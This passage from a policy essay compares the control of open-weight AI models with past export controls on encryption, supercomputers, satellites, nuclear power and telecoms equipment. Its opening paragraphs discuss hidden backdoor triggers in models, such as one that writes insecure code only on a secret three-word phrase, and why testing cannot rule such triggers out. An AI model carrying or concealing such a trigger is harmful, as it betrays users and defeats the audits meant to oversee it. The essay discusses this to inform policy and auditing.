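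Bias is much easier to find when the tester has some idea what to look for. Jiralerspong and Bricken suspected political differences before they began. Most of the patterns their method marked as unique to one model had no important effect on its behaviour, and some narrower pro-China patterns turned up in only two or three of five runs. They did find one unexpected mechanism, which makes OpenAI's gpt-oss refuse to reproduce copyrighted text. But they worked with models of 8 and 20 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading open-weight models.

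A deliberate hidden trigger would be even harder to find. Suppose a model wrote insecure code only when its prompt contained a certain sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are 10¹² such sequences, and a tester who tried 1,000 a second would need about 32 years to try them all. American officials worry about back doors of this kind in Chinese models. Albergotti reports that nobody has produced solid evidence of one, but passing current tests doesn't rule one out in any model, Chinese or otherwise.

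Omissions are also difficult to trace. If a model produces little information about a protest, its developer may have removed the relevant pages from the training text, or censors may have deleted them from the internet years earlier, and the weights look much the same either way. Waight and colleagues could measure state propaganda in training text only because they had the text. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta don't publish the training text for their main models. The Swiss developers of Apertus do, so anyone can search it for material they suspect is missing.

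## What earlier dual-use technologies suggest

People on every side of the argument about open-weight models appeal to history. American senators compare Chinese models with Huawei's telecoms equipment. Opponents of export controls compare weights with the encryption software of the 1990s, and people who want international inspection often think of nuclear power. Earlier cases are useful for testing whether an argument that was right about one technology holds for another. They can't be used to predict what will happen to AI, because each depended on its own politics and accidents.

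Four questions help to show where a comparison works:

1. Can people copy the technology at no cost? If they can, a single leak may supply everyone.
2. Does making or using it take a scarce input, which somebody could withhold?
3. Can outsiders verify how buyers use it? If they can, a supplier can sell it on conditions.
4. Do rival suppliers exist? If they do, buyers can go elsewhere when one supplier refuses them.

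### The costs of controlling too much and too little

William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the US Commerce Department, describes the basic problem in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*. If a government controls too little, an adversary may buy something that strengthens its army. If it controls too much, its own companies lose sales that would have paid for their next products, and foreign buyers turn to other suppliers, even if the substitutes are worse. Reinsch says this has already happened with satellites, high-performance computers and encryption, among other technologies.

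He thinks each camp in Washington ignores one of these drawbacks. Those who want to keep American technology at home assume that nobody else will match it, while those who want to sell it everywhere overlook how much of it will reach China and Russia through smugglers and careless sellers. He argues that such leaks mattered less when the United States had no close rival.

The harm from over-control is also easier to see than the harm from under-control. A company knows at once when it loses a sale and can complain to Congress, but a foreign weapons laboratory doesn't announce what it has bought. Public debate will therefore tend to include more evidence of over-control, regardless of which does more harm.

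Reinsch finds no policy that avoids both drawbacks and concludes that the United States should mainly try to "run faster" than its rivals. This advice is sensible for a country with leading AI companies, but it doesn't help an official decide whether to allow a particular export.

### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. According to an essay from CEPA, a Washington think tank, opponents of controls on open AI models see the American encryption rules of the 1990s as a warning.

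Until 1996 the United States classed encryption products as munitions. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), which takes the side of those who opposed the controls, reports that in 1994 officials would refuse most applications to export software with keys longer than 40 bits. The purpose of this technical test is clear from how long it takes to try every possible key. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so a 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion. A machine that tried a billion keys a second would need 18 minutes to try them all, compared with more than two years for a 56-bit key and about 10²² years for a 128-bit one. Critics said the government had set the limit at what its intelligence agencies could break.

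Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program that encrypts email, did the most to undermine the limit. Its author, Philip Zimmermann, gave it to friends to distribute, and it appeared on the internet on 6 June 1991. American prosecutors investigated him for about three years over its spread abroad. They dropped the case on 11 January 1996, according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996). By then PGP had long been available around the world. In *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary* (2021), Zimmermann recalls that the investigation made PGP more popular. He also recalls that a retired National Security Agency (NSA) official told him the agency had worried most about the source code, because it would teach other people to write strong encryption.

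Publishing a model's weights spreads its abilities more than the skill needed to build it. Someone who downloads the weights can use the model without learning how to train another, whereas a programmer who read the source code of the encryption program PGP could learn how to write a similar one.

The rules also treated the same code differently on paper and on a disk. In 1994 the engineer Phil Karn asked whether he could export a cryptography textbook and a floppy disk containing the code printed in the book. The State Department allowed the book but restricted the disk. MIT Press then published PGP's entire source code as a book, and *Author's preface to the book* (Zimmermann, 1995) describes its publication as a matter of civil liberties. Volunteers in Europe later scanned printed PGP code and rebuilt the program from it. Nobody could do this with the largest models, because three trillion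 parameters, printed at 5,000 a page, would fill 600 million pages.

#### The Bernstein case

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method he called Snuffle. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for him by two to one. It held that the First Amendment protects cryptographers' source code because they use it to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It also held that the government could not require a licence before publication while officials had "boundless discretion" and applicants had no firm deadline or access to a court. Officials had 90 days to decide, but could exceed that limit by referring a case to the president.

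The case didn't establish that the government can't restrict published software, although supporters of open weights sometimes cite it as if it did. The judges said their decision was narrow and expressed no view on object code, the version that computers run. The dissenting judge thought source code was mainly a tool, since most people who export it want to encrypt messages rather than discuss cryptography. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the appeal court withdrew the decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government loosened the rules before that hearing, and in 2003 Bernstein lost because he no longer had standing to sue. Another appeal court ruled in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, but it left open whether the export rules were lawful.

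A court might well treat weights as closer to object code than to source code. The *Bernstein* judges relied on the fact that people write source code for other people to read, and hardly anyone can read a list of trillions of numbers. A developer could reply that researchers publish and study weights to communicate scientific results, but no court has yet accepted that argument.

The judges' objection to unlimited discretion applies more easily to AI. If the Commerce Department required a licence before anyone could publish weights, and judged applications only by "national security and foreign policy interests", it would repeat the fault the judges found in the encryption rules. A published threshold with a deadline and a right of appeal would be easier to defend. Hosted access is different because a court may see it as the sale of a service rather than publication.

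#### What moved policy

President Clinton transferred most encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's controls in late 1996. At first the administration offered easier exports to companies that would keep spare keys for the authorities. Companies and foreign governments mostly rejected the offer. In 1998 the administration let companies export 56-bit products without a licence, and in September 1999 it announced plans to remove almost all limits on retail products, whatever the key length. The January 2000 rules also freed publicly available source code. Restrictions remained for sanctioned countries and some foreign government users.

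Kehl and colleagues credit a long campaign by companies, engineers and civil liberties groups. By 1999 a bill to relax the controls had 258 sponsors in the House of Representatives, a majority. A 1998 study projected that the rules would cost the economy $35 billion to $95 billion over five years, though the wide range suggests a good deal of guesswork. The *Bernstein* ruling came four months before the announcement.

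These pressures arrived together, so it's hard to say which was decisive, but foreign competition was probably necessary. A June 1999 survey found more than 500 foreign companies making or distributing encryption products in nearly 70 countries, and found the products comparable in quality to American ones. Without those suppliers, American companies would have found it much harder to argue that the controls hurt only Americans. *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, a scholarly history, also describes the controls of the early 1990s as increasingly ineffective.

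Overly strict export controls on encryption also harmed Americans. Some companies couldn't afford to make two versions of a product, so they sold Americans the weaker one they were allowed to export. Similarly, in June 2026 an order about foreigners led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone. The weak encryption also outlasted the rules. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could still force many browsers and websites to use "export-grade" keys from the 1990s, which by then took only hours to break.

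Open-weight models resemble encryption software in how easily they can be copied, but the comparison is weaker on almost everything else. Snuffle's code took up less than four printed pages and needed no special machine, while a frontier model is very expensive to train and a large one needs a data centre to run. A good cipher stays useful for decades, whereas users of a model soon want a better one. Encryption also mostly protects its user, but a capable model can be used to attack a network as well as protect one, so the internet's success with free encryption does not show that every open model will make people safer.

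### High-performance computers

American export controls on powerful computers relied on a numerical threshold, as today's rules on chips and compute do. Officials measured a computer's speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Exporters needed a licence to send computers above a set speed to countries such as China, India and Russia.

At the start of the 1990s, the US government defined a supercomputer as a machine that exceeded 195 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). By January 2002, exporters could send China machines of up to 190,000 MTOPS without a licence. *Export Controls* (2002), from Congress's audit office, the GAO, reports seven revisions since 1993 and a nearly thousandfold rise in the threshold.

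A thousandfold rise in the limit over eight years means it doubled about every ten months. Processor performance was then doubling roughly every 18 months, which comes to about fortyfold over eight years, so faster chips explain only part of the rise. The first limit had also been far too low for the market of 1993, and manufacturers were putting more processors into each machine. Officials also raised the limit when industry asked them to.

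#### Linking smaller machines

A limit on each machine also left buyers free to combine several. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that people had linked ordinary, uncontrolled computers into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, when the limit for a single machine going to China was 28,000. One American weapons laboratory warned that a rule that ignored clusters gave "a false sense of security".

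Clusters were imperfect substitutes because, without the manufacturer's software, their owners had to do much of the job scheduling and data transfer by hand. A 2001 Defense Department analysis concluded that a cluster was less capable than a single powerful machine, while the State Department thought clusters had made the controls unworkable. Today's chip rules face the same problem, though the American rule on remote access counts closely linked data centres together.

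In 1995 Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, at Stanford, tried to establish where control was still possible. Their study, *Building on the Basics*, identified computers whose export nobody could effectively control and compared the rest with what government work required. The reasoning amounts to a condition that any useful threshold must meet:

performance anyone can obtain < threshold < performance the dangerous use requires

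An export threshold for computers has to sit above the performance of ordinary machines and below the level useful to weapons designers. As ordinary machines improve, eventually no threshold meets both conditions. An American nuclear agency reported in 2001 that machines capable of 10,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) or more would be of significant use to China's weapons designers. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) reports that new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS by 2004. From then on, no threshold could have kept that much computing power from China. Stricter limits might have delayed its designers by a few years.

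The same condition applies to AI. A threshold based on hacking ability can keep that ability from people only until somebody publishes a model that has it, which now takes about half a year. A threshold based on the compute needed to train a frontier model can work for longer, because very few buyers can assemble that many chips.

#### Industry's number

The rise to 190,000 MTOPS in January 2002 shows how a technical threshold can change for nontechnical reasons. The law required the president to tell Congress how widely computers at the new level were available abroad, what military uses they had and how those uses would affect American security. The justification named ten companies whose machines would soon reach that level. GAO asked all ten and found that one was making such a machine. The prediction had come from industry, and the Commerce Department had not done its own study.

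Defense officials told the auditors that the new limit was based on the market and on a view of what the government could still control. Computers at or below that limit could meet 98% of the Defense Department's own computing needs. Few sales were at stake, since in 2001 companies applied for only 16 licences for computers at or above the old limit of 85,000 MTOPS, and officials approved 15.

The American government couldn't easily check what buyers did with their supercomputers. American officials still had more than 700 inspections to carry out in China because the Chinese government decided when they could visit. The Senate Subcommittee on International Security, Proliferation, and Federal Services held a hearing in 1998 after Congress learned that Russian and Chinese nuclear weapons complexes had obtained American supercomputers following an earlier relaxation of export controls. China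 returned one supercomputer in 1997, but returning a model's weights would achieve nothing because the buyer could keep a copy.

#### A new measure that aged too

In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with a measure called adjusted peak performance (APP). It counts only calculations on long, 64-bit numbers, in trillions per second, and gives more weight to vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once:

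APP = 0.9 × speed of vector processors + 0.3 × speed of other processors

According to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the new formula removed an "inflation" in the old one, which had given machines credit for calculations on short numbers. Removing that credit was reasonable for nuclear simulations, which need precision, but modern AI mostly uses short numbers. Nvidia's H100 performs about 15 times as many operations per second on 16-bit numbers as on 64-bit ones. The measure officials had designed for one dangerous use therefore largely missed AI. The present rules on AI chips use a different formula, which also counts calculations on short numbers.

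Revisions continued under the new measure. The U.S. Department of Commerce raised the threshold in 2011. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* raised it again in 2014, as did its *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* in 2016. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the president had again failed to answer the three questions in full.

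A threshold could work for a long time if officials revised it every year using independent evidence. The American record suggests that they will instead revise it late and rely on evidence from the companies that sell the product. The same could easily happen to the limits of 10²⁵ FLOP in Europe and 10²⁶ in China's draft.

### Commercial satellites

Satellites are the clearest example of foreign rivals turning an American export control into a selling point. In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built communications satellite crashed seconds after launch. Engineers from American satellite companies helped review the accident without an export licence. A congressional committee later concluded that their advice had helped China improve its rockets, which have much in common with missiles.

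Congress reacted by putting all satellites and their parts, however ordinary, on the munitions list from March 1999. Their export now fell under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the rules for weapons. A foreign satellite with even one listed American part fell under the same rules. A French company that used such a part in a satellite for a Chinese customer needed US permission to deliver the satellite, and the US wouldn't grant it for China.

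The French manufacturer Alcatel, whose satellite business later became Thales Alenia Space, responded by designing satellites without listed American parts and advertising them as "ITAR-free". Chinese rockets launched several, including Chinasat 6B in 2007. Customers with no connection to China also had reason to want them, to avoid American paperwork and delay. European parts makers gained a market they might not otherwise have had.

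The products were less independent than the label suggested. Thales Alenia dropped the line around 2013, after American officials decided that the munitions list covered some parts an American supplier had sold as uncontrolled. A Chinese model advertised as free of American controls may have the same weakness if it runs on American chips.

#### The disputed loss

The amount of business lost because of the rules is still disputed. Widely quoted figures put the American share of commercial satellite sales at 73% in 1995 and 25% in 2005, and an industry association estimated that manufacturers lost $21 billion in sales between 1999 and 2009. But the first comparison starts four years before the rules changed. Demand also collapsed after the telecoms boom ended in 2000, and European manufacturers were becoming stronger anyway. Counts by revenue, number of satellites and type give different results.

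The market is also small enough that a few contracts can noticeably change market shares. If customers order 20 large satellites in a year, each order accounts for five percentage points. By about 2010 the American manufacturer Space Systems/Loral was again winning many of the large orders, although the controls were still in force. The controls very probably reduced American companies' sales somewhat and gave European suppliers a reason to replace American parts, but the figures can't show that the controls caused most of the decline.

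Estimates of what the June 2026 order cost Anthropic, or of what restrictions on Chinese models would cost, will have the same problem. Users often change models, so a fall in market share after a control takes effect is weak evidence that the control caused it.

#### The reform

In 2012 the Defense and State Departments reported that the government could safely move most commercial communications satellites off the munitions list. Congress gave the president the power to do so in January 2013, and the main changes took effect in November 2014. Satellites with military functions or unusually high performance stayed on the list. For example, an observation satellite remained a munition if its telescope had an aperture of more than 35 centimetres. Officials later raised that limit to 50 centimetres.

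The reform replaced a rule that covered every satellite with a technical test based largely on what a satellite could do. But exports to China, the country that had caused the original alarm, remained banned on political grounds, even for ordinary models. The reform took 15 years, partly because the classification was written into law and only Congress could change it. A control that an agency can revise is easier to correct, although the agency can also tighten it overnight.

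### Nuclear power

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed at the United Nations that countries share nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. Under the programme that followed, Atoms for Peace, the United States supplied research reactors, fuel and training to countries that promised not to use them for weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, gradually took over checking that countries kept this promise. Some people propose a similar bargain for AI, in which other countries would get assured access to frontier models in return for safety commitments.

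The bargain works because inspectors can count nuclear material. They compare a plant's records with what they measure:

missing material = opening stock + deliveries − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50, ships 60 and has 82 left, 8 kilograms are missing. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly the amount from which someone could make a bomb. Real measurements have errors, so in a large plant inspectors also need cameras, seals and surprise visits.

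Nuclear material accounting, which checks for missing material, doesn't work for weights, because copying a file leaves the original in place and nothing goes missing. It works for chips, which inspectors can count and match to serial numbers, but a count shows only where the chips are. A reactor's fuel carries traces of how the reactor was run, while an ordinary chip keeps no lasting record of whether it trained a medical model or a weapon. Gomes's proposal for chips that produce signed records is meant to provide such a record.

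#### India's test

Early nuclear suppliers often asked for promises of peaceful use but not for inspections. Canada agreed in 1956 to give India a research reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. India promised to use both only for peaceful purposes, but the agreements didn't let outsiders check. India extracted plutonium from the reactor's spent fuel and tested a nuclear device on 18 May 1974. It called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion, so it could claim to have kept its promise.

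A customer with hosted access to a model can abuse it in a similar way, by promising not to use it for weapons and then describing forbidden work as defensive research. The provider can at least read the requests, which gives it more information than Canada had about the reactor. A developer that has handed over the weights can't see how they are used and has to rely on the promise.

#### Whether shared rules stayed free of politics

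After India's test, seven suppliers, including the United States, the Soviet Union and France, began to meet in London to stop buyers from playing one supplier off against another. The group, now called the Nuclear Suppliers Group, published its guidelines in 1978 and currently has 48 member governments. Since 1992 its members have generally agreed to supply nuclear goods to a country only if it accepts inspection of all its nuclear facilities. The five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises are exempt.

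Politics continued to shape the rules. Under the treaty, only countries that tested a device before 1967 count as nuclear powers and may have the bomb. India never signed, but in 2008 the suppliers' group exempted it from the inspection condition, mainly because the United States wanted a closer relationship with it. Pakistan, which also never signed, got no exemption, but China kept building reactors there, arguing that earlier contracts covered them. Because the group decides by consensus, China has since been able to keep India from joining.

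But the shared rules did limit political discretion. The United States had to persuade 44 other governments before it could sell India reactors, and India agreed to open 14 of its 22 power reactors to inspection. A single supplier acting by private letter wouldn't have needed the other governments' agreement or the inspections.

A suppliers' group for AI would have to include China, because it supplies the best open-weight models. The Nuclear Suppliers Group included both the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War, so rivalry alone doesn't rule this out. The larger obstacle is that model weights, unlike uranium and reactors, can't be withheld once they are public. Such a group would have more control over chips and unreleased models.

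### Telecoms equipment

Huawei became the world's largest telecoms equipment maker with the help of Chinese state banks, which lent customers money to buy its products. Sharma cites a Samsung executive who told British lawmakers that no company seeking a profit could match the terms. American officials feared that China could use the equipment to spy or to shut down networks in a war.

The United States then found that removing equipment costs much more than refusing it. Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from rural American networks. Approved costs rose to $4.98 billion, and Congress had to provide another $3 billion. The work is still unfinished six years after it began. Seven senators cited this programme when they urged the Commerce Department to examine Chinese AI models. They worry that customers will again adopt a cheap Chinese product, the government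 will object late, and replacing it will be expensive.

Buyers' experience was more mixed. In 2006 ZTE, Huawei's state-controlled Chinese rival, offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion of credit to build a national network. Western lenders wanted Ethiopia to open its telecoms market, but ZTE's offer did not require this. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But Ethiopia had awarded the contracts without competition and owed money for more than a decade, and it lost bargaining power. It recovered some by splitting the next contract between ZTE and Huawei. A second supplier helped even though both were Chinese, which supports the advice that importing countries keep several AI models in use.

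#### Britain's technical review

Britain tried for years to judge Huawei's equipment on technical grounds. From 2010, a centre funded by Huawei and partly overseen by British intelligence officials examined the company's products. In 2019, the centre's oversight board reported serious faults in Huawei's software but did not blame them on the Chinese state. The centre also had trouble confirming that British networks were running the code it had inspected.

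In January 2020 the British government decided that Huawei could supply up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of new networks. It reversed the decision in July and ordered operators to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. Officials explained that new American sanctions had cut Huawei off from its usual chips, so they could no longer vouch for its future products. Their technical judgement may well have been sound, but it changed because of American policy. An importing country that tested Chinese models carefully could also have to revise its judgement if Washington restricted the chips they run on.

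#### Where the comparison fails

A mobile network needs software updates from its manufacturer for as long as it runs, and the company's engineers often maintain it. The manufacturer could in principle spy through an update or refuse to supply one. A downloaded model needs no connection to its maker, and its owner can check that every copy matches the file that testers examined. Britain's inspectors found this kind of check hard to make with Huawei's code.

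Replacing a model is also cheaper than replacing Huawei equipment, which rural operators must send crews up their towers to remove. A company that gives up Qwen can keep its computers. The senators' figures for Huawei are therefore a poor guide to the cost of giving up a Chinese model.

One of their worries still holds, which is that a hidden trigger in a model working as an agent could do harm without any message from the model's maker. But despite years of searching, nobody has publicly confirmed that the Chinese state spied through a Huawei back door. Sharma thinks China's power came instead from being the supplier everyone had to return to, so she worries more about later versions of models than about back doors.

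### Which comparison fits weights, hosted access and chips

| Technology | Free to copy? | Scarce input | Can outsiders verify its use? | Rival suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption software | Yes | None | Hardly | More than 500 foreign companies by 1999 |
| High-performance computers | No, but buyers could link cheaper ones | Fast processors, which soon became common | Only with the host government's help | Few at the top, many below |
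| Commercial satellites | No | Specialised parts and launches | Partly | Several, mainly in Europe |
| Nuclear power | Designs yes, material no | Uranium and plutonium | Yes, if inspectors have access | Few at first, more later |
| Telecoms equipment | No | The manufacturer's parts and updates | Partly | A handful |
| Published weights | Yes | Chips, for the largest models | Hardly | Several Chinese, American and European developers |
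| Hosted access | No | The provider's private weights and its chips | Yes, by the provider | A few at the frontier, more just behind |
| AI chips | No | Advanced factories | Location yes, purpose with difficulty | Few, with China catching up |

Encryption is the best comparison for weights that are already public. Controls on those weights would probably bind law-abiding companies, miss the people they were meant to stop and lose support as foreign suppliers multiplied. The comparison is much less useful before publication, because only a few organisations can train a frontier model, whereas a student could write a cipher. A government therefore has a real chance to intervene before a model is released. Whether it should depends on how dangerous the model is measured to be, which the history of encryption can't establish.

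Telecoms equipment most resembles hosted access, because in both cases the supplier may be able to watch its customers and cut them off. The senators' comparison would be far stronger if they applied it to DeepSeek's app, and a foreign government could fairly apply it to Claude or ChatGPT. Satellites are the more useful warning for the supplier's own government. After the June 2026 order, Sakana advertised with the same pitch that sold ITAR-free satellites. Customers can change models much faster than a satellite operator can change manufacturers, so excessive controls on hosted models could drive customers away sooner.

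The earlier computer controls are the closest precedent for chip controls. Both rely on a performance limit, which can miss machines that buyers link together or measure the wrong kind of calculation. The main difference makes chips easier to control, because only a few companies can make today's best AI chips, whereas in the 1990s ordinary factories soon made processors as fast as the restricted ones. Because these chips are scarce, inspectors could count them much as they count nuclear material. But uranium stays useful for bombs indefinitely, while a chip is out of date within a few years and millions of people have ordinary uses for it. A licensing system for chips would need the access to buildings that nuclear inspectors have, and it would need to revise its performance limits much better than the computer controls did.
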